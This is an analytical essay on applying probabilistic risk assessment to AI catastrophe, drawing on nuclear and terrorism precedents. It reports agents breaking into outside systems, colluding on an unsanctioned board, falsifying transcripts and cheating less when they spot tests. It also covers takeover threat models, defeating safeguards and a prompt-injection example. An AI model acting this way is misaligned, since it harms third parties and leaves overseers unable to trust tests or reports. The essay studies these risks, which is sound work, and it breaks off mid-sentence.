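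In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI has also described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure, which METR did not investigate.

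Anthropic's cases also came from cybersecurity tests. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and by September it had found a fourth. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

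Anthropic described the behaviour as reckless and based on biased reasoning, since the models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. It had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models, so in NASA's terms the risk was underappreciated rather than unknown. But Anthropic's checks before release did not show how severe the problem was.

Anthropic then re-created the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is some evidence that developers can reduce a known problem between generations. If each later generation cut the rate by the same proportion, it would fall below 1 in a million after 13 more generations. However, the later models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic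 is cautious about predicting what they would do in a real one.

This record is far less complete than the nuclear one. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. METR's investigators had to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, whereas failed equipment in a nuclear plant doesn't alter its own maintenance records. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst.

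### Incidents per what?

A rate needs a denominator, and the published figures offer several:

| What counts as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 141,006 test runs that might have had internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| The six runs that made up those incidents | the same 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| All four Anthropic incidents | about 481 million transcripts in a wider search | 1 in 120 million |
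| A severely harmful action by Mythos 5 | simulated repeats of its incident | about 80% |
| OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face | about 1,200 agents on the message board | about 58% |
| The same OpenAI agents | tens of thousands of agents launched | roughly 1% to 4% |

Anthropic's highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of almost 100 million. The rates are all correct, but they measure different things. In many of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no internet access and no reason to attack anything, while the simulated repeats all put the model in a situation that had already led to harm.

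The numerator is uncertain too. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people first believed only one or two agents were responsible. An assessor could count the attack as one failure or 700, but one is more accurate for most statistical purposes because the agents were working together. Anthropic's four incidents were not independent either, since they all occurred in tests built by the same outside company.

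The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could have done serious harm and had some reason to. Nuclear analysts faced the same problem with safety equipment that rarely operates, and estimated how many times each system had been needed to work. An AI developer could similarly record every run in which a model came across working credentials, an open network connection or a way to disable its monitoring.

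That would give a rate of intrusions. To get a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would also need a score for each incident, as in the nuclear programme. If each of Anthropic's four incidents had a 1-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe, the scores would add up to 4 in a million, but at 1 in 1,000 each they would add up to 4 in 1,000. A nuclear analyst can choose between such figures because the plant's PRA shows which barriers remained between the event and a meltdown. No comparable model exists for the path from a computer intrusion to a permanent loss of control.

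AI developers have one advantage in that they can rerun an incident. One of Anthropic's models, built for internal research, stopped its attack after it identified the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Reruns like these can show how likely a model was to go further, but not whether people would have stopped it.

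An assessor who tried to build confidence from safe operation would have to decide what counts as a mishap. The calculation requires a record without mishaps, so it does not apply if intrusions count, because several have already happened. If only catastrophes count, the record contains no mishaps, but largely because past systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### The first system that could take over

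Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that collecting a longer record cannot fix this problem. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence with current methods. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding the cause and trying again. That works for AI as long as people can survive the failure and correct the system. At some point, however, developers will build a system that could take control if it tried, and if their safety methods fail on that system, they will not be able to correct it and try again.

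Yudkowsky and Soares also expect methods that worked on weaker systems to fail at this point, because the situation is new. Suppose a weak model has goals that conflict with its developers' goals. It could not win a confrontation, so behaving well may serve its own goals best. A model with no such goals would behave well too. Both models produce the same clean record, so even a long one does not make either model more likely than it was before.

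A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. People notice an evident failure, such as a flat tyre, at once and can usually fix it unless it is catastrophic. They may not discover a hidden one, such as a flat spare, until an emergency. The engineer fears that training models to pass tests for deception also teaches them to conceal it, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones.

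The main reply is that people can learn useful things from weaker systems before facing one that could take over. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this in a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, though he accepted that people could not recover from a successful takeover. If capabilities grow gradually, the first system able to take over will be only slightly more capable than its predecessor. Systems with a 1% or 10% chance of success should come before one with a 90% chance, and some of these earlier systems will probably try too early or get caught. The incidents of 2026 partly fit this argument. Models did harm that people could survive, developers studied it, and later models did less of it in simulation.

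Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there will be a first system able to take over is hard to dispute, assuming that developers keep making AI more capable. People disagree about how much that system will resemble earlier ones, which depends partly on how fast AI improves. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. If AI improved that quickly at hacking or persuasion, developers might still release several new models during the year. But they would have to learn from each failure before releasing the next model, and the nuclear regulator took three years to publish its first major precursor report.

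Warnings also help only if people act on them. A relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977, but that warning didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later, when another relief valve stuck open.

### What would favour each view

Both sides would expect recorded misbehaviour to fall, so the drop from 80% to 30% does little to settle the argument. Developers may be solving the problem, or failures may be becoming hidden. The drop could also reflect evaluation awareness, if models behave better when they recognise a test.

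Successful predictions would be more informative. Before testing a new model, a developer could publish a forecast of how often and how severely it will misbehave, based only on earlier models. If such forecasts stayed accurate, even across large jumps in capability, they would support the gradual view. It would also support that view if monitors caught a series of clumsy attempts to escape control, and each new kind of failure appeared first in a mild form.

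The opposing view would gain support if a model failed severely in a way that earlier models had shown no sign of. It would also gain support if models behaved well when misbehavior offered little gain, but worse as its chance of success rose. Researchers could look for this second pattern now, on a scale where failure is harmless, though they would need test situations that the models could not tell from real ones.

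The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic had already seen the kind of misbehaviour behind its incidents, as expected on the gradual view, but had not foreseen how severe it would become. Even a long run of accurate forecasts would leave considerable doubt about the next one, as a run of successful products did in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. A body deciding whether to lift a ban would need strong reasons, beyond the forecasts themselves, to believe that the next AI was the same kind of system as its predecessors.

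## What changes when the system can recognise and defeat the test?

Measured failure rates may greatly understate the danger from an AI system that can recognise a test and look for weak points in its safeguards. If the system behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a clean test record is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. If it chooses its actions to suit the safeguards it faces, nobody can assign those actions a fixed probability in advance. It may also find one plan that defeats every safeguard, in which case multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives far too low a probability of catastrophe.

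The closest precedent is a dispute among American risk analysts about terrorism. Terrorists also study defences before they act, and the analysts disagreed about whether probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers had developed for machines, could account for that.

### One plan against three safeguards

Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI system and a catastrophe, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million.

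Now suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a single strategy defeats all three, and that the system will find and use the strategy if it exists. The total becomes:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

That is 1,000 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared strategy. A fourth safeguard with the same 1% failure rate would reduce the chance of all the safeguards failing independently to 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay at about 1 in 1,000 unless the new safeguard blocked the shared strategy.

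Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa show in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) that the same reasoning applies to common-cause failures in nuclear plants. If the shared cause is a bad batch of fuel, engineers can try to estimate how often this happens from the records of similar plants. But when an opponent is looking for a shared weakness, the chance of failure depends on how well the opponent searches.

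Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, each with an independent 1-in-a-million chance of defeating all the safeguards. A system that picks a plan blindly has a 1-in-a-million chance of success. A system that can work out beforehand which plans will succeed needs only one that works, so its chance is about 1 in 1,000. If it could examine a million such plans, its chance would be about 63%. Real plans resemble one another, so the chance would probably rise more slowly, but it would still rise with the system's ability even if the safeguards stayed the same.

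*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) concludes that component failure rates are not enough for advanced AI, because the system can discover and exploit previously unknown ways to fail. The paper compares the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

### The bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment to guide spending on biodefence. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using an event tree much like those used to assess nuclear reactors. The tree included steps for the terrorists' choice of target, their choice of pathogen and their attempts to obtain it. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' decisions.

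DHS asked the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, to review the method. The resulting report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised mathematical mistakes and needlessly complicated models. Its more basic objection was that the probability that an adversary chooses a particular action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The council recommended that nobody base decisions on DHS's assessment until DHS had corrected it.

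*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 to explain the problem. In its example, experts assessing the threat in advance would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and aeroplanes as its weapons, multiplied them, and dismissed the risk as insignificant.

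This example is weaker than it looks, because even a correct analysis would give any one plot a tiny probability. There are so many possible plots that the total could still be large. The committee's better argument was that terrorists pick the plots they expect to do the most damage. An analyst should therefore give those plots more weight, and revise the weights whenever the defences change.

DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a technical review of the committee's draft. It said the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. One committee member had defended that idea at a meeting in 2007. DHS also pointed out that a simpler analysis it had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings.

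Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled experts for the DHS review, published a longer defence of PRA with three co-authors in 2010. They doubted that any single method would be enough to assess terrorism risk, but thought PRA could contribute. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote their central claim that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered systems.

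That seems right as a point about degrees of belief. But Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, and Louis Anthony Cox argued that an analyst's probability of attack can still lead a defender to make bad decisions.

### What the attacker knows

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker reads the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he carries out the third. Because of the ranking, the attacks that the experts considered most likely now have no chance of happening. Another attacker might attempt whatever the experts ranked first, in which case even a random ranking would prove correct.

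Keeping the ranking secret does not remove the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so B looks like his obvious choice, and a defender following a standard analysis would protect heavily against B.

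But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. The table shows the consequences, assuming he chooses plan A if he learns that both would succeed.

| | Attacker cannot check | Attacker can check B | Attacker can check both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Chance of a failed attempt | 40% | 28% | 0% |
| Expected deaths, heavy defence against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
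| Expected deaths, light defence against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know what the attacker can check has no single correct probability for each attack. Brown and Cox recommend listing the possibilities and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here is the light defence against both. But if the attacker turns out to be unable to check, the light defence results in 60,000 more expected deaths.

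In the second row of the table, an attacker who can check both plans never makes a failed attempt, so the defender sees either a successful attack or nothing. This case matters for AI because Christiano's hope that weaker AI systems will try to take over too early and get caught depends on those systems misjudging their chances. A system that judged its chances well would not make the failed attempts that could serve as warnings.

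Past data can also mislead. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, type A attacks had succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, even though B worked better for both skilled and unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while unskilled attackers succeeded 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. A had the higher overall rate because skilled attackers had mostly used A and unskilled attackers had mostly used B. Defenders who concluded from the overall rates that A was the greater danger, and strengthened their defences against it, would push both groups towards B. An AI incident record could have the same flaw if one kind of attack has usually failed only because weak models tried it.

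Brown and Cox (2011) used this example in a separate reply to Ezell to answer the suggestion that analysts can allow for what terrorists know. They argued that trying to do this may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not.

### Letting the attacker choose

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three methods the committee proposed to replace the experts' guesses. In each one, the analyst specifies what the attacker wants and can do, then calculates the attacker's best move. The simplest converts the event tree into a decision tree, where the attacker takes the branch with the highest expected damage. Another has three stages: the defender invests, the attacker observes the investment and responds, and the defender then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The third is a game-theoretic model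 that also allows for uncertainty about the damage each attack would cause.

Brown and Cox's two attacks can illustrate such a calculation. Suppose this time that the attacker sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible, but cannot check his plans beforehand.

| Defence | Attacker's best response | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | B | 600,000 |
| Heavy against B | A | 300,000 |
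| Light against both | B | 120,000 |

The defender chooses the last row. The calculation also gives how likely the attacker is to choose each of A and B, so nobody has to guess.

DHS objected that these models assume the attacker knows which choices will do the most damage. Its own analysts could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack after years of work on computer models, and it thought terrorists would do worse. The objection is fair when the attacker is a terrorist, since a defender that assumes an all-knowing one might spend its budget on attacks no real group could carry out. It is much weaker when the attacker is a superintelligence, which by definition would be better at this kind of analysis than the people defending against it.

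Game-theoretic models have two other limitations that matter more for AI. The attacker in the model can choose only from attacks the analyst has listed, while a real attacker can invent others. The analyst must also specify what the attacker wants, which may be the main unknown for an AI system, so the analyst still has to supply the probability that the system would turn on people at all.

### Assuming that the attack happens

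In nuclear security, the US regulator describes a reference attacker, which it calls the design basis threat, rather than estimating how often attacks will happen. The description covers details such as the attackers' weapons, their training and whether an insider helps them. A plant's operator must show, partly through mock attacks, that its defences would stop such an attacker.

Analysts can then treat the attack as certain and estimate only the chance that the defences fail. Suppose guards intercept the reference attackers in time in 95% of exercises and defeat them in 90% of those cases. The defences therefore succeed in 85.5% of exercises and fail in 14.5%. The plant's yearly risk also depends on how often anyone attacks.

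Youngblood and colleagues, writing about cyberattacks on nuclear plants, call estimates of attack likelihood "controversial at best". They argue that a credible assurance of safety has to rest on the difficulty of a successful attack, not on the claim that attacks are unlikely. But they acknowledge they do not yet have a working measure of difficulty for cyberattacks.

An assessor could treat an AI system in the same way, by assuming that it will try to cause a catastrophe and estimating how likely the safeguards are to stop it. The advantage is that the assessor doesn't need to know the system's goals. If the safeguards would fail 1 time in 1,000 against a determined attempt, the risk from that attempt is at most 1 in 1,000, however likely the system is to make it.

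That limit holds only if the reference attacker is at least as capable as the real one. A nuclear regulator can recruit former soldiers to play the attackers, but nobody can safely use a superintelligence in that role. If human experts and weaker AI systems take its place and fail, the test shows that the safeguards can withstand opponents of that ability. A successful attack would be much more informative, because a stronger system could presumably do the same.

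### A clean record when the model recognises tests

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, assuming the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Suppose instead that it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but sometimes misbehaves when it does not. The tests it recognised then provide no evidence about how often it misbehaves the rest of the time, so the tester should count only the tests it did not recognise.

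| Share of 3,000 clean tests that the model recognised | Tests that count | 95% upper limit on its failure rate when it does not recognise a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 96% | 120 | about 1 in 40 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 63% |
| All | 0 | none |

If the model recognised 96% of tests, the tester would need 75,000 clean tests to support the original figure of 1 in 1,000, and if it recognised all of them, no number of clean tests would be enough.

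The model's ability to recognise tests has just as large an effect on an assessor's degree of belief. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in 1 unrecognised run in 100, and a 90% chance that it never would. After 300 clean tests, the 10% should fall to about 0.5% if the model cannot recognise tests. If the model recognises 96% of them, the probability should fall only to about 9%.

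How often the model suspects a test in real use also matters. Suppose it suspects one in 96% of tests and 90% of real uses, and misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect one, at a constant rate. It then has no suspicion in 4% of tests and 10% of real uses, so it misbehaves 2.5 times as often in real use. If it suspects a test in only 4% of real uses, it misbehaves 24 times as often. A model that is equally suspicious in both settings would misbehave equally often in both, so its test results would need no correction for suspicion.

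### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives one of the highest published figures. It reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The share of cases in which the model was sure it was being tested could be much lower.

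Anthropic used a stricter measure for the same model. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. By this measure, Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Awareness may influence a choice without making it safer, and cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

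Chinese models show the same trend. They went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to a group called Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

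Developers accept that evaluation awareness weakens their results. According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that it affects how confident the company can be in a model's safety. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI call it a "real challenge for interpreting and trusting evaluation results" in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*.

### Suspecting a test and acting on it

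A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. The post by cheema calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its written principles for Claude, under which the model may point out a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences could be real. A model with perfect invariance could recognise every test without making the results any less reliable.

Hsu and Arnesen provide the main evidence that a model's awareness of being tested often has little effect on its behaviour. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference.

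Telling a model what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use, so some of the poor test results may reflect wrong guesses about what the tester wanted. This is reassuring about those models, but a model that guessed correctly could look safer in tests than it is.

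*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in one recent model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The result is also compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line told the model roughly what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

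The two experiments suggest that the error can go in either direction. An assessor who knew only Fable 5.2's 7% would underestimate, by a factor of almost five, how often it cheats without the added line. One who relied on OpenAI's tests would have been too pessimistic about real use. Neither error can be used as a general correction for other models.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in reconstructions of its security incidents, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. An assessor would expect the improvement to carry over to real use only if they attributed it to the training.

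Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. AISI's researchers recommend treating it as important evidence of a failure of alignment, even when the model says it thought nobody real would suffer, because that stated belief may be an excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

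Developers can measure how well tests predict ordinary misbehaviour by comparing test results with real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference. This comparison does not work for a takeover, because a model waiting for an opportunity would behave well in both tests and real use until it made the attempt.

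## What has happened when this method was applied to AI?

Researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI, but nobody has used it to produce a credible probability of catastrophe. The most developed models estimate the yearly cost of cyberattacks by people who use AI. They rely on expert judgement at many points where a reactor analyst would have failure records. There appears to be no complete quantitative model for loss of control over AI.

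### Bands in place of exact probabilities

The broadest attempt is the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues. AI has no agreed list of initiating events, so they give assessors a checklist of the system's "aspects" and ask them what harm each could lead to. The checklist covers the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, and its "affordances", meaning what its surroundings let it do, such as use the internet. It also covers the people, institutions and ecosystems the system could harm, so assessors can work backwards from a harm as well as forwards from a capability.

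Assessors imagine each aspect in turn at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, with everything else unchanged. They look for harm the system could do by failing at its task or by succeeding at something nobody wanted. A fuller assessment also examines pairs of aspects, since knowledge of hacking is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

For each hazard, the assessors trace the steps that lead to harm, estimate how likely each step is given the earlier ones, and combine the estimates. They report a band because an exact figure would suggest more precision than they have. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. A lookup table, partly reproduced below, then turns the likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

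| Deaths, at least | Risk level at 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Risk level at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Risk level at 1 in 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 700 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3.5 million | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 500 million | 7 | 8 | 9 |

One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant that answers questions by searching a collection of documents and can add new documents to it. An attacker gives the assistant a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant stores it, retrieves it later while answering a routine question, and follows the instructions by sending confidential data to an outsider. The pathway starts with a capability (managing data without supervision) and ends with harm to people's privacy.

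As an illustration, suppose the assessors estimate a 20% chance that an attacker plants such a document within a year, a 30% chance that the assistant then retrieves and obeys it, and a 10% chance that nothing stops the data from leaving. The product is 0.6%, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the breach would cost $50 million, it falls in the lowest severity band, $10 million to $200 million. Together, the two bands give a risk level of 3.

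Because each risk level covers a range of probabilities, it usually takes a large error to change the level. If the true chance were 0.2%, the risk level would still be 3. But if the first two steps were each three times as likely as the assessors thought, the chance would be 5.4% and the level would rise to 4.

### What the bands rest on

Assessors estimate the probability of each step from whatever evidence they can find. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, for example, Wisakanto and colleagues would count that as partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it. They acknowledge that estimates for new kinds of harm depend heavily on expert judgement and that another team might not reproduce them.

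The boundaries between severity bands are a convention and were not derived from records of disasters. They come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Multiplying 21 by 34 gives 714, rounded to 700 deaths. Multiplying 714 in turn by 55, 89 and 144 gives the remaining boundaries, up to 500 million deaths. The starting point was chosen to suit practical scales of harm, and the accelerating growth is meant to reflect how AI's effects could cascade.

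The framework gives familiar examples to help assessors judge likelihood, but it mistakenly places a straight flush in poker (about 1 in 72,000) in a more likely band than four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200). The error does little harm, but it involves odds that anyone can calculate, unlike the odds that an AI system will evade its monitors, which nobody can calculate.

The scale is also least informative about the risks that matter most to a body deciding whether to lift a ban. A catastrophe that kills 500 million people falls in the same severity band as one that kills everyone, and both score 9 whether the chance is 1 in 100 or close to certain. The scale has no probability band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so an assessor could not record a chance of 1 in a billion.

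The summary of an assessment gives the highest risk level of any scenario, not a total. This stops minor scenarios from diluting a serious one, but it hides how risks add up across scenarios. For example, if 1,000 separate scenarios each have a 2-in-a-million chance of killing at least 500 million people, each scores 7 and the summary level is also 7, although the total chance is about 1 in 500 and would score 8. A separate table counts the scenarios in each band, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

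The 2025 paper does not apply the framework in full to any particular AI system. The framework consists of a method and a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet was in early user testing when the paper came out.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, chose a narrower subject and tried to produce numerical estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's six-step method, which the organisation has applied to cyberattacks.

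SaferAI's modellers started by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories allowed 560 combinations. They discarded implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favoured attacks that were already common or where AI would help most, which left nine scenarios.

Next they split each scenario into factors:

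expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each of several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving from one computer to another. In the third step of the modelling, the modellers estimate every factor for attackers who do not use AI, relying on past attacks where they can.

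The fourth step is to choose measurements of AI ability that could show how much these factors will change. SaferAI selected two benchmarks from more than 20. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to find.

In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into risk. SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts how likely a particular attacker would be to complete a particular step of an attack if an AI model could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) then led the experts in a discussion of their answers, and the experts made new estimates.

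Finally, a computer combines the experts' ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random sampling that reactor analysts also use. The result is a range of possible yearly damage.

A made-up example shows how increases in several factors multiply. Suppose 50 groups each make 100 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the cost per success by a fifth each, and doubles the attempts per group and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $288 million a year, almost six times as much.

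### What the cyberattack models found

The nine experts completed only one scenario, in which moderately skilled attackers use ransomware against a small company. The work took eight weeks and cost $10,000. Their median estimate of yearly damage was higher with the best AI agents of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

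The uncertainty also grew substantially with capability. The experts had seen what existing AI could do, but had to guess how attackers would use something better. This makes the method much harder to use on superintelligence, which would be far beyond the end of the scale, where any two systems that solve every task get the same score even if one is much more dangerous.

SaferAI learned more about which steps matter. Without AI, attackers found it harder to gain extra privileges on a computer they had entered than to spread to other computers. With the AI of late 2025, spreading became harder than gaining privileges, so a defender might put more effort into preventing it. The damage estimate also depended much more on BountyBench than on Cybench, probably because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic. As with the reactor study WASH-1400, findings like these can be useful even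 if the total is wrong.

Because human experts are slow and expensive, SaferAI tested whether AI models could make the estimates instead. On the ransomware scenario, the models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but the models gave more conservative estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage. This supports using AI for similar questions, though the test didn't check either set of estimates against real attacks.

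Using AI systems as estimators raises a further problem when the catastrophe is loss of control. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop of 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn of circularity when AI systems help to assess systems of the same kind. A model that recognised the purpose of the questions might give biased answers. If it had its own reasons to want a successor released, it could report a low probability.

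### Independence, defences and missing checks

SaferAI treats the factors in its models as independent and lists this among the models' weaknesses. Suppose that each of the four factors in the example above could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and that the central estimate of the total is $50 million. If the errors are independent, some will tend to cancel out, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 9 (3 raised to the power √4), which gives a range from about $6 million to $450 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is 81 (3⁴), and the range is from about $600,000 to $4 billion.

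Errors in AI risk models probably tend to go in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is also likely to be good at helping that software avoid detection. An expert who underestimates one ability may well underestimate the other. But an analyst who wants to account for such links has many to estimate, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

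A Bayesian network can represent these links. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Some of the people who wrote the workshop paper had proposed using one to judge when AI-enabled cyber threats cross a risk threshold. But the tables quickly become large. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also has no loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

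SaferAI's models leave out that response too, because they hold defences constant while AI improves. AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws, so the models may overstate future damage. The effect will vary, since a small water company may adopt new defences long after attackers adopt new tools.

SaferAI also hasn't checked the models against real incidents, although it plans to. That will be difficult even for cyberattacks. Records of software flaws rarely show whether an attacker used AI, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to tell what they could have done without it.

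### Does breaking the problem into steps help?

SaferAI modelled its approach on WASH-1400. One critic replied that the comparison with reactors is misleading, because breaking a meltdown into steps helps far more than breaking a cyberattack into steps. The critic recommended describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking them to estimate the total damage it will do.

The critic had two main reasons. First, multiplying the estimates for each step ignores how people react to attacks. A profitable attack attracts more attackers, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences. Experts can take such reactions into account when they estimate the total, but not when they answer a question about a single step. Second, experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers' choice of model hides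 that disagreement.

SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind. It cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down led to better estimates, but accepted that they might not apply here. It also conceded that recombining the steps might lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions. Murray and colleagues had similarly conceded that a detailed model will inevitably miss some of the ways an attack could happen.

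The available data favour the critic on accuracy:

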